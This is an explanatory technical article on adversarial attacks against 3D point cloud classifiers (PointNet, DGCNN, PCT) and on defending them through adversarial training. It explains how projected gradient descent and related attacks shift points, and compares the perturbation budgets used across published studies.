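# Adversarial training of 3D point cloud classifiers with projected gradient point-shifting attacks

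## What is a point cloud classifier, and what does an attack on it look like?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object or a scene. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes such a set and names the object, such as a chair, an airplane or a bottle. Driverless cars and robots use similar networks to recognise what their sensors pick up. An attacker who moves the points by small, well-chosen amounts can make the network misname an object that a person would still recognise. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Adversarial training defends against such attacks. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD, an iterative search for a damaging shift), and then trains the network on the shifted clouds with their correct labels.

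### Point clouds

A computer stores a cloud of $n$ points as a table with one row per point and one column each for x, y and z. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so a network must give the same answer for all $n!$ possible orderings, as Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) point out in *PointNet*. Unlike pixels, the points don't lie on a grid, and their coordinates vary continuously.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists 3D scanners, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) and RGB-D cameras (which record depth along with colour) as sources of 3D data. Researchers also make point clouds from computer-aided design (CAD) models by sampling random points on the triangles that form each model's surface, taking more from larger triangles. Tests usually use 1,024 points per object.

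### How a network turns points into a label

Most of these classifiers have the same general form. A small network computes a list of numbers, called features, for each point. A pooling step merges the features of all points into one vector in a way that ignores their order, typically by keeping the largest value of each feature. An ordinary classifier then turns that vector into one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. For PointNet, the network that Qi and colleagues introduced, this is

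$$f(X) = \gamma\Big(\max_{x_i \in X} h(x_i)\Big)$$

where $X$ is the cloud, $x_i$ is one of its points, $h$ is the per-point network and $\gamma$ is the final classifier.

The pooling step greatly affects accuracy. When Qi and colleagues fed the raw list of points into a plain network, it classified 24.2% of shapes correctly on a standard 40-class test. Sorting the points first raised this to only 45.0%. Max pooling reached 87.1%, against 83.8% for average pooling.

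**PointNet** processes each point independently until the pooling step. The same small network expands every point's three coordinates into 1,024 features, and pooling then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points. Removing a point that supplies none of these maxima would therefore not change the output. Qi and colleagues call the points that do supply them critical points, and found that they roughly form the object's skeleton. The full network, which also contains two small sub-networks that align the input and the features, scored 89.2% on the same test.

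**DGCNN** (dynamic graph convolutional neural network) adds information about local shape. In *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) connect each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and compute a feature for every connected pair from the point's position and the offset to its neighbour. The maximum over the pairs becomes the point's new feature. The network stacks four such layers and rebuilds the neighbour graph for each one from the latest features, so points on two distant legs of a table can become neighbours in a deep layer. Without the neighbours, the design reduces to PointNet. DGCNN scored 92.9%.

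**PCT** (point cloud transformer; Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) uses self-attention, the mechanism behind language models. It first thins the cloud to 256 points, each of which carries information about its neighbourhood. The network then computes a query, a key and a value vector for each point. The match between one point's query and another's key sets a weight, and each point receives the weighted sum of all the values, so every point can influence every other. PCT passes on the difference between this sum and the point's old features, which worked better in the paper's tests than passing on the sum itself. After four attention layers, the network pools the features with both the maximum and the average. Its accuracy was 93.2%.

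### The test data

The 40-class test is ModelNet40. It comes from ModelNet, a large collection of CAD models that Wu, Song and colleagues assembled to train an early 3D network in *3D ShapeNets* (2014). ModelNet40 has 12,311 shapes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Some of its classes, such as chairs and stools, are hard even for people to tell apart, so probably no network can eliminate all of the remaining error. ModelNet10 is a smaller set of 10 indoor categories, with 3,991 training and 908 test shapes according to TIB's *ModelNet10, ModelNet40, and ScanObjectNN*. Princeton University, which distributes both sets, aligned the orientation of the ModelNet10 shapes by hand.

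CAD shapes are complete and free of noise, unlike real scans. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) built ScanObjectNN in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* to measure the difference. They picked 2,902 objects in 15 classes from scans of real indoor rooms. The scanned objects have holes, missing parts and uneven point density. In harder versions, they left in pieces of the background, or shifted, rotated and rescaled the box that cuts the object out of the room.

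None of the six networks that they trained on ModelNet40 reached 50% on these scans, even with the background removed and testing limited to the 11 shared classes. DGCNN did better when trained on the scans themselves, reaching 86.2% on cleanly cut objects and 78.1% on the hardest version. A robustness figure from ModelNet40 therefore describes performance on tidy shapes, and there is no strong reason to expect the same figure on sensor data.

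Before training or testing, researchers centre each cloud and rescale it. Qi and colleagues fit it into a sphere of radius 1. Uy and colleagues scale the coordinates to the range from −1 to 1, a cube with edges of length 2. The choice matters because the attacker's budget, ε, is in these rescaled units. In the cube, a budget of 0.05 lets each coordinate change by up to 2.5% of the edge length, or 2.5 centimetres for a one-metre-tall chair that fills the cube from top to bottom.

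### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately modified, usually within a set limit, so that the network gets it wrong. For point clouds the modification can take three forms:

- A shifting attack moves existing points and leaves their number unchanged.
- An adding attack places new points, often near the surface.
- A dropping attack deletes points, typically the ones the network depends on most.

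Attacks that shift points are the easiest to measure. Each moved point can be compared with its original, so the size of the attack is the overall size of the coordinate changes. Added points have no original and dropped points have no new position, so for these attacks researchers count the affected points or measure how far each new point lies from its nearest original.

Shifting also seems to do the most damage. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained a separate DGCNN on ScanObjectNN against each form of attack, then attacked each network in the same way. The networks classified 77.1% of clouds correctly when the attack removed 100 points, 63.5% when it added 100, and 30.9% when it shifted points. The comparison isn't quite even, since the shifting attack may move all 1,024 points. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense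 on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) object that moving every point is hardly possible in practice, whereas real scans do lose points when something blocks the view. A point-shifting attack is therefore better treated as a worst-case test of the network than as a prediction of what an attacker would do to a car's LiDAR.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the network's error changes as each coordinate changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can build adversarial clouds against a different network and hope that they transfer. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has the harder task of producing a particular one, such as "bed" for a bottle. White-box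 gradient attacks are the standard test for defences, and researchers are still refining them. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025), for example, combines weighted gradients and adaptive step sizes with random splits of the cloud into smaller parts.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test clouds that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so a weak attack makes any network look robust. Papers about attacks tend to report the attack success rate instead. Some calculate it only over clouds that the network classified correctly before the attack, in which case subtracting it from 100% does not give robust accuracy.

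### How badly an ordinary network fails

Sun and colleagues trained DGCNN on ModelNet40 without adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 91.5%, or about 2,258 of the 2,468 test shapes. They then ran 200 steps of PGD against it, moving each coordinate by at most 0.05 on axes running from −1 to 1. Its robust accuracy was 3.2%, or about 79 shapes. Accuracy also fell for the other designs, from 88.7% to 0.3% for PointNet and from 92.1% to 2.3% for PCT.

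Tests with random noise are a poor guide to how a network will do against an attack. Qi and colleagues found PointNet robust to random noise on the coordinates, and deleting half the points lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points. But random noise pushes 3,072 coordinates in unrelated directions, so most of the effects cancel out. An attacker with the gradient can push every coordinate in the direction that increases the error, so thousands of tiny effects add up.

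### Early attacks and defences

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, published at a conference in 2019, carried out the first extensive study of attacks on these networks. They mention one concurrent study, which had applied existing attacks to PointNet with little effect. Their own method looks for a modified cloud $x'$ that minimises

$$f(x') + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

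Here $f$ (an attack loss, not the classifier above) measures how far the network is from choosing the attacker's target label, and is zero once the attack works. $D$ is the distance from the original cloud $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The method searches for the smallest change that works, trying ten values of $\lambda$ for each cloud, with no fixed budget.

In one study, researchers took 25 test shapes from each of ModelNet40's ten largest classes and tried to make the classifier label each shape as each of the other nine classes. Shifting the points succeeded in all 2,250 attempts. The average change to a cloud, measured as the square root of the summed squared point movements, was 0.30 for objects inside a ball of radius 1. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is less than 0.01 per point. Adding scattered points also worked every time, and adding three small clusters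 worked in 99.3% of attempts.

The shifted clouds rarely fooled other networks, though. They fooled DGCNN 1.9% of the time, and a second PointNet that differed only in its random starting weights 5.5% of the time. The method itself may be part of the reason, since a cloud changed just enough to fool one network lies barely across that network's decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues, working in parallel, also saw poor transfer from plain gradient attacks, but they improved it significantly by accumulating the gradient over successive steps, so weak transfer is not much of a defence.

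Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, adapted gradient attacks and adversarial training from images to point clouds. During training, they attacked each cloud with a single step along the gradient and averaged the loss on the clean and attacked versions. They compared this with two simpler defences, one that deletes outliers (points unusually far from their neighbours) and one that deletes the 100 points with the largest gradients. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified clouds, from 16 easily distinguished ModelNet40 classes, that PointNet misclassified after the attack.

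| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outliers deleted | High-gradient points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Ten steps, limit on the whole cloud | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Ten steps, same limit for every point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |

Adversarial training worked well against the one-step attack used in training, but barely worked against a ten-step attack that moved the points more evenly. Deleting outliers did better in every row of the results table, though it lowered accuracy on clean clouds by 2.6%. Liu and colleagues concluded that point cloud networks are easy to attack but easier to defend than image networks.

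Later work has undermined that conclusion. The attacks in their comparison did not account for the deletion step, so an attacker who knew about it could have done better. An attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence is called adaptive, and Sun and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have since broken most defences that clean up the input. Adversarial training has remained effective for longer, but with a stronger attack during training than the single gradient step of 2019. This stronger attack, PGD, takes several smaller steps and pulls the cloud back within the budget after each one.

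## How does projected gradient descent move the points?

An attacker with a limited budget looks for the shift that makes the network as wrong as possible. The usual measure of wrongness is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it rises as that probability falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

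$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's parameters, which stay fixed during the attack. For a point cloud, $\delta$ is a table of shifts with one row per point, and $S$ is the set of shifts within the budget. $S$ is most often the l∞ ball, in which no coordinate moves by more than ε. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so this ball is a 3,072-dimensional cube with edges of length 2ε.

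No formula gives the maximum loss, because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks. But the attacker can compute the gradient at any given cloud with one forward and one backward pass through the network, so PGD follows the gradient towards a peak.

### The update rule

Sun and colleagues, in their 2021 study, write the point-shifting attack as

$$x^{s+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{s} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{s}} L(x^{s}, y; F)\big)\Big), \qquad x^{0} = x + U(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

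- $x^{s}$ is the shifted cloud after $s$ steps, and $F$ is the network under attack.
- $U(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ is the random start. It adds a separate random number between −ε and ε to every coordinate.
- $\nabla_{x^{s}} L$ is the gradient of the loss, with one number per coordinate.
- $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each of these numbers with +1, −1 or 0.
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which returns the nearest cloud inside the ball around $x$.

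It may look wasteful to compute a gradient and then keep only its signs. The reason lies in the shape of the ball. For a small step $d$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x^{s}+d) \approx L(x^{s}) + \sum_j g_j d_j$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for coordinate $j$. Under an l∞ limit each $d_j$ may lie anywhere between −α and α, whatever the other coordinates do, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The best choice is +α where $g_j$ is positive and −α where it is negative, however large or small $g_j$ is. The loss then rises by about α times the sum of all the $|g_j|$, and no other step within the limit does better. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this for images. For a simple linear classifier the sign step is exactly the worst case, while for a deep network the approximation holds only near the current input. That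 is why PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

Projection is easy for the same reason. The squared distance between two clouds is a sum with one term per coordinate, and each coordinate has its own allowed interval. To find the nearest allowed cloud, the attacker only has to clip each coordinate to its interval:

$$\Pi(x')_j = \min\big(x_j + \varepsilon,\ \max(x_j - \varepsilon,\ x'_j)\big)$$

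*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the same clipping on images, with a second limit that keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. The point cloud rule has no such limit, so a point at the edge of the normalised cube can move slightly outside it.

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more probable.

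PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running it from 100,000 random starts around individual test images. The runs ended at local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from two sets of small images, so it is only suggestive for point clouds.

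### One point followed through seven steps

Sun and colleagues train with a budget of 0.05 and seven steps of 0.01. In an example with these settings, the random start offsets one point by (+0.030, −0.040, +0.010) from its true position, and the gradient signs for its three coordinates stay at (+, +, −) throughout.

| After step | x offset | y offset | z offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.030 | −0.040 | +0.010 |
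| 1 | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.000 |
| 2 | +0.050 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| 3 | +0.050 (clipped from +0.060) | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.050 (clipped) | 0.000 | −0.030 |
| 5 | +0.050 (clipped) | +0.010 | −0.040 |
| 6 | +0.050 (clipped) | +0.020 | −0.050 |
| 7 | +0.050 (clipped) | +0.030 | −0.050 (clipped from −0.060) |

The x offset reaches its limit at step 2, and clipping cancels every later step in that direction. The z offset reaches its limit at step 6. The y offset starts near the opposite limit and never reaches the one it is moving toward, because it has 0.09 to travel and seven steps cover at most 0.07. In a real attack, the other 1,023 points also move, so the gradient signs can change from step to step and an offset can move back from its limit.

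The point finishes 0.077 from its true position, more than the budget of 0.05, because the l∞ budget limits each coordinate separately. A point can move at most 0.05 along an axis but up to 0.087 towards a corner of the cube of allowed positions. Rotating the object therefore changes which moves are allowed, which doesn't happen when the l∞ limit applies to pixel brightness.

### The l2 version

The l2 ball limits the whole cloud at once. The attacker squares all 3,072 coordinate changes, adds them up and takes the square root, and the result must not exceed a limit $\rho$. The steepest step of length α now points along the gradient itself, so the attacker divides the gradient $g$ by its length instead of taking signs:

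$$x^{s+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{s} + \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\Big)$$

Projection applies to the total shift $\delta$ from the clean cloud. If $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ exceeds $\rho$, the attacker multiplies $\delta$ by $\rho / \lVert\delta\rVert_2$, which shrinks every point's shift by the same factor without changing its direction.

If the gradient at one point is ten times as long as at another, an l2 step moves the first point ten times as far, while a sign step moves both by α in every coordinate, unless a gradient entry is exactly zero. The l∞ ball sets the same limit for every point, while the l2 ball limits the total movement and lets an attacker concentrate most of it on a few influential points. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, set the l2 limit to a chosen number times $\sqrt{3n}$, where $n$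 is the number of points. With their smallest setting, 0.08, the limit for 1,024 points is 4.4. In principle, an attacker could move a single point by that whole distance, which is enough to cross a cube with edges of 2.

Points with the same movement limit can move different distances. In PointNet, a point that supplies none of the pooled maxima has a gradient of zero, so neither kind of gradient step moves it. The random start still shifts it, and it may begin to supply a maximum once other points have moved.

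Sun, Koenig and colleagues found that the choice of norm mattered when they attacked GvG-PointNet++, a defended network. The network predicts the object's centre from each local patch of points and ignores patches whose prediction is far off. To exploit this mechanism, an attacker has to spoil many predictions at once. An l∞ attack with a budget of 0.05 did so and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An l2 attack on the same predictions left accuracy at 2.7%, although its limit allowed an overall shift more than six times as large. The l∞ attack also ran for 200 steps and the l2 attack for only 50, so the norm may not explain the whole gap.

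Liu and colleagues take a middle way by dividing each point's gradient by its own length, so that every point moves the same distance but can move in any direction. A sign step allows only eight diagonal directions when no gradient entry is zero. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests, the three kinds of step succeeded about equally often when repeated. However, the whole-cloud l2 attack pulled some points far out of place, while moving every point the same distance produced no such outliers.

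### FGSM, BIM, MIM and C&W

Several other attacks on point clouds are close relatives of PGD.

| Attack | Start | Step | What limits the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Clean cloud | One sign step of size ε | The single step |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | Clean cloud | Repeated small sign steps | Budget ε |
| MIM (momentum iterative method) | Clean cloud | Sign of an accumulated gradient | Budget ε |
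| PGD | Random position in the ball | Repeated small steps | Budget ε |
| C&W (Carlini and Wagner) | Varies | Descent on a combined objective | A penalty on distance |

FGSM applies the linear approximation across the whole ball, moving every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to the limit of its allowed range. Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM, which updates the direction at each step and differs from l∞ PGD only in its starting point. Some versions set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. Starting from the clean cloud, these versions move each coordinate by at most ε in total, so they never need clipping.

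MIM adds a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g^{s+1} = \mu\, g^{s} + \frac{\nabla_{x^{s}} L}{\lVert \nabla_{x^{s}} L \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{s+1} = x^{s} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{s+1})$$

The division keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum. With $\mu = 1$, the usual setting, earlier gradients keep their full weight, so a coordinate keeps moving in the same direction until opposing gradients outweigh them.

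Sun, Koenig and colleagues ran these attacks with a budget of 0.05 on adversarially trained PointNets. The standard version with max pooling classified 72.8% of clouds correctly under FGSM but only 24.3% under 200 steps of BIM, so testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. Momentum had no consistent effect. It lowered accuracy from 23.3% to 14.5% with median pooling but raised it from 33.5% to 37.5% with sum pooling.

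The C&W attack reverses the problem: instead of raising the loss within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest shift that works. This is the method that Xiang and colleagues used against PointNet, with the attack loss

$$f(x') = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ is the target. Once the target has the highest score, the attack only reduces the distance. The search is expensive. Sun, Koenig and colleagues try ten weights on the distance with up to 500 steps each, or as many as 5,000 gradients per cloud, against 200 for their standard PGD test. The result is a distance for each cloud, which doesn't translate directly into robust accuracy at a given budget.

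Not every attack called C&W uses this search. In the supplement to their 2021 study, Sun and colleagues ran a targeted C&W attack inside an l∞ ball of radius 0.05. It succeeded on 98.3% of clouds against an ordinary PointNet and on 11.2% after adversarial training. The attack had to produce a particular wrong label to succeed, so some of the other 88.8% of clouds may still have been vulnerable to misclassification.

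### What is different about point clouds

PGD was used on images before point clouds. The update rule is the same for both, but pixel brightness is stored as a whole number, while point coordinates are continuous. Kurakin and colleagues changed brightness by one level per step. An attacker moving points can make the steps as small as the available computing power allows. Sun and colleagues use steps of 0.01 in training and 0.005 in testing.

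A changed pixel also stays where it was in the picture, whereas a shifted point can leave the surface it was sampled from. The norm treats a shift along a tabletop the same as an equally long shift off it, though only the second changes the visible shape. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) argues that attacks that limit only the size of the offsets tend to leave clearly visible outliers, which also makes the attacks easier to defend against. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues rescale each point's shift to the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud. In their tests on PointNet with all 40 classes, this reduced the success rate of the ten-step l2 attack from 90.1% to 77.0%.

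The third difference is that moving the points changes the network's own connections, such as the neighbour graph in DGCNN. The gradient is computed with the current connections fixed, so it does not account for how the next step will change them. When one neighbour replaces another, the loss can change in a way the gradient does not reflect. Networks that thin the cloud by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen, have a similar problem, because a small shift in a point chosen early can change every later pick.

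Sun, Koenig and colleagues left such networks out of their adversarial training experiments, arguing that layers without a usable gradient would make the training ineffective. The imperfect gradient seems to be only a minor problem for the attack itself, since PGD defeats an ordinary DGCNN almost completely.

### Weighted gradients and adaptive steps

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, from 2025, keeps the basic loop but changes how far each point moves. It multiplies each point's step by the length of that point's gradient divided by the largest gradient entry in the cloud. If the step direction is the point's own normalised gradient, the result is the full gradient divided by the same number for every point. The attack then moves the points in the same proportions as an l2 step, but inside an l∞ ball.

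The second change is that the step size adapts to each cloud. The attack makes a trial step and measures how much of the initial attack loss it removes. With the paper's settings, the step size stays the same if the trial removes more than 4%, is multiplied by 1.6 if it removes less, and is multiplied by 0.8 if the loss doesn't fall. An extended version splits the cloud at random into four subsets, tries a step on each of their 15 possible combinations, and moves only the combination that best balances attack progress and distortion.

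Against an ordinary DGCNN on ModelNet40, the weighted attack succeeded on 99.7% of clouds with an average l2 shift of 0.33, compared with 1.09 for the best earlier attack. The subset version reached 100% with an average shift of 0.30, but took about five times as long. The earlier attacks already succeeded on at least 99.7% of clouds, so the improvement is that the points move less. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't measure how small the shifts are within that budget, so these results give no reason to expect lower robust accuracy for adversarially trained networks.

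### A second meaning of "PGD"

Some papers use the name PGD for a different attack. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, describe PGD as a method that projects each shifted point onto the plane of the surface triangle it was sampled from. They list plain repeated gradient steps separately, as IFGM (iterative fast gradient method). The projection they describe comes from Liu and colleagues, who called it gradient projection:

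$$p_{\text{proj}} = p' - \vec{n}\,\big[\vec{n} \cdot (p' - t_1)\big]$$

Here $p'$ is the shifted point, $\vec{n}$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the triangle, and $t_1$ is one of the triangle's corners. The formula removes the part of the shift that would move the point off the surface. For a point on a flat tabletop, a shift of (0.02, −0.03, 0.04) becomes (0.02, −0.03, 0). If the point has slid past the edge of its triangle, a further step moves it back to the edge. The object keeps its shape, and only the density of points on its surface changes.

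Projecting the shifted points onto the object's surface makes the attack much weaker. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the full ModelNet40, adding this projection cut the success rate of the ten-step l2 attack from 90.1% to 26.0% on PointNet, and from 96.4% to 24.5% on its successor PointNet++. High accuracy against this kind of "PGD" is therefore no evidence of robustness to the usual kind, which projects onto a norm ball. Readers can tell which kind a paper uses by checking what it projects onto. The surface version also needs the triangles of the original 3D model, which a raw sensor scan doesn't include.

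## How far may a point move, and are the published budgets comparable?

Adversarial training gives every shifted cloud the label of the original, so the budget has to stay below the size at which a chair stops looking like a chair. If the budget is far below that size, training leaves out larger shifts that an attacker could use without changing the correct label. The researchers who introduced the most common budget, 0.05 per coordinate, chose it by judgement.

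### Where 0.05 comes from

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Sun, Koenig and colleagues say they set ε = 0.05 empirically because they knew of no quantitative study of how much point shifting people can tolerate. They showed a set of attacked clouds and judged that the objects were still recognisable. Sun and colleagues kept the value in 2021 but described it as "at the edge of correct human predictions", and neither paper reports a test on people.

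The 2021 study also compares 0.05 with 8/255, a common budget for attacks on images. On axes from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.05 is 2.5% of the range, and 8/255 is 3.1% of the range from black to white. The percentages are close, but the first measures a change in shape and the second a change in brightness.

The two budgets also serve different aims. Image attacks are usually designed to be hard to notice. A point cloud shifted by 0.05 can look obviously noisy but still be clearly recognizable as a chair, and for training it only matters that the object stays recognizable.

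Later studies have tested people, but their results don't determine what ε should be. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) showed 20 participants a random mix of clean clouds and clouds altered by backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants modified examples in the training data. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* collected preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Its attack penalises distance instead of fixing a budget, so those preferences don't translate into a limit either. The missing experiment is to show people clouds attacked at several values of ε and record when they start to name the wrong object.

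How far a point may move probably depends on the data. Sun, Koenig and colleagues found that people couldn't correctly recognise some of the clean scans in ScanObjectNN, so a budget based on human recognition would be zero for those scans. Real scans are already noisy, though, which makes small shifts harder to spot. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) reports that the changes its attack made to real scans looked no different from ordinary noise.

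An attacker can defeat an undefended network with a budget well below 0.05. In Sun, Koenig and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced a PointNet's accuracy from 88.3% on clean data to 7.1% with a budget of 0.01, and to 1.3% with a budget of 0.05. The larger budget is useful mainly for telling defended networks apart.

### What a shift of 0.05 does to an object

The budget lets a point move up to 0.087, which can take it past its nearest neighbour. A sphere of radius 1 has a surface area of 4π ≈ 12.6, so if 1,024 points cover it evenly, each has an area of about 0.0123 and the typical spacing is √0.0123 ≈ 0.11. With random sampling, which Sun and colleagues use, the points bunch up and the average distance to the nearest neighbour is only about half that, or 0.055.

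An attack may destroy details smaller than the budget. The one-metre-tall chair, whose coordinates can each change by 2.5 cm, might have legs 4 cm thick. The attacker could then push opposite faces of a leg outwards until the leg is 9 cm thick, or inwards until the faces pass through each other. The seat and back would hardly change, and most people would probably still call the result a chair.

The same budget means very different distances for different objects, because researchers rescale every cloud to the same size.

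| Object filling the cube lengthwise | 0.05 along one axis | Longest possible move of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, 10 cm | 0.25 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Chair, 1 m | 2.5 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Car, 4.5 m | 11 cm | 19 cm |
| Airplane, 30 m | 75 cm | 130 cm |

A sensor's error doesn't grow with the length of the object. Automotive LiDAR typically measures range to within a few centimetres, so for a car the budget is several times the sensor's error, while for a cup it is much smaller than the error. No single value of ε can therefore represent sensor noise across all 40 classes.

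The rescaling also varies. Qi and colleagues fit each object into a sphere of radius 1, while Sun and colleagues (2021) use a cube with edges of 2. A long, thin object such as a guitar comes out at nearly the same size either way, but a cube-shaped box has edges of only 1.15 in the sphere, so a shift of 0.05 is 4.3% of an edge instead of 2.5%. Coordinates inside the sphere also lie between −1 and 1, so a paper that gives only this range could have used either method. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) give only the range and follow PointNet's default training setup, so they may have used the sphere. If so, their shift of 0.05 is up to 1.7 times as large, relative to the object, as the same shift in the 2021 paper.

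### The budgets in use

Other researchers use quite different limits. Ji and colleagues train with an l∞ budget of 0.20 and test with 0.16. *PointCAT* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a variant of adversarial training in which a second network learns to produce the shifts, limits the combined shift of all points in the cloud. Its l2 limit is $\delta\sqrt{3n}$, the same form that Sun, Koenig and colleagues use, and the paper reports δ. Lou, Jia and colleagues, in *Hide in Thicket* (2024), test their attack on networks that they trained with an l2 budget of 1. The supplement to *APC* (2026), which presents a defence that cleans up attacked clouds, gives a budget of 0.5 for its PGD attack but doesn't name a norm.

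We can compare these limits by the average change per coordinate when the attacker uses the whole budget. The average here is the root mean square, which is the square root of the mean squared change. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and √3072 ≈ 55.4, so dividing a whole-cloud l2 limit by 55.4 gives this average, which is δ in the formula above. Under an l∞ limit of ε, the attacker reaches the largest average by moving every coordinate by ε, which makes the total l2 shift 55.4 times ε.

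| Study and use | Stated limit | Size of the cloud | Largest total l2 shift | Largest average change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, training and testing | l∞, 0.05 | Cube with edges of 2 | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| Ji and colleagues, training | l∞, 0.20 | Not stated | 11.1 | 0.20 |
| Ji and colleagues, testing | l∞, 0.16 | Not stated | 8.9 | 0.16 |
| Huang and colleagues, training | l2, δ = 0.04 | "Unit cube" | 2.22 | 0.04 |
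| Huang and colleagues, targeted tests | l2, δ = 0.08 | "Unit cube" | 4.43 | 0.08 |
| Huang and colleagues, untargeted tests | l2, δ = 0.02 | "Unit cube" | 1.11 | 0.02 |
| Liu and colleagues, training and untargeted tests | l2, 1 | Sphere of radius 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Lou and colleagues, training | l2, 1 | Not stated | 1 | 0.018 |
| *APC*, testing | 0.5, norm not stated | Not stated | 27.7 if l∞, 0.5 if l2 | 0.5 if l∞, 0.009 if l2 |

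*APC* does not state whether its limit of 0.5, in the last row, applies to each coordinate or to the whole cloud. If it applies to each coordinate and the cloud fills a cube with edges of 2, any point may move a quarter of the object's length along each axis, and little of the shape would survive. If it applies to the whole cloud, the average change is under 0.01. The results favour the whole-cloud reading. On one version of ScanObjectNN, an undefended DGCNN still classified 22.5% of attacked clouds correctly, and an adversarially trained one 85.0%. Sun and colleagues' undefended DGCNN scored only 3.2% on the easier ModelNet40, at an l∞ budget of 0.05. *APC* also cites Liu and colleagues for the attack, and their main version uses a whole-cloud limit. *APC*'s budget is therefore probably smaller than Sun and colleagues', even though the number is ten times larger.

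Ji and colleagues' budgets are the largest of those whose norm is clear. On axes from −1 to 1, their training budget would let each coordinate of a point on the one-metre chair shift by up to 10 cm. The budgets may be this large partly because Ji and colleagues test with attacks made on a different network, which are weaker than white-box attacks. The surface projection they describe under the name PGD would also limit the damage to the shape.

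### Why no formula converts one norm into the other

The average change makes budgets look more comparable than they are, because an l2 limit and an l∞ limit can each allow shifts that the other forbids. In a cube with edges of 2, Huang and colleagues' training limit allows a total l2 shift of 2.22. An l∞ attack that moves every coordinate by 0.05 produces a total shift of 2.77, which exceeds that limit. But the l2 limit lets an attacker move a single point by the full 2.22, which the l∞ limit forbids.

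One budget is certain to be at least as strong as another only if its ball contains the other ball completely. For an l∞ budget of 0.05 and 1,024 points, this gives two thresholds:

- If δ is 0.05 or more, the l2 ball contains the whole l∞ ball, so the strongest possible l2 attack does at least as much damage.
- If δ is 0.0009 or less, the l2 ball fits inside the l∞ ball, because even a shift concentrated in one coordinate stays below 0.05.

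Geometry alone doesn't determine which attack is stronger when the l2 budget lies between these values, which are 55 times apart. Most of the l2 budgets in the table fall in this range.

Whether one budget's ball contains the other's can depend on how the cloud is scaled. Huang and colleagues write that they rescale each object "into a unit cube", which usually means a cube with edges of length 1, half as long as Sun and colleagues'. On that reading, their limits must be doubled to compare them with Sun and colleagues', so δ = 0.04 becomes 0.08. That l2 ball would contain the whole l∞ ball, but it would not if Huang and colleagues meant the cube from −1 to 1.

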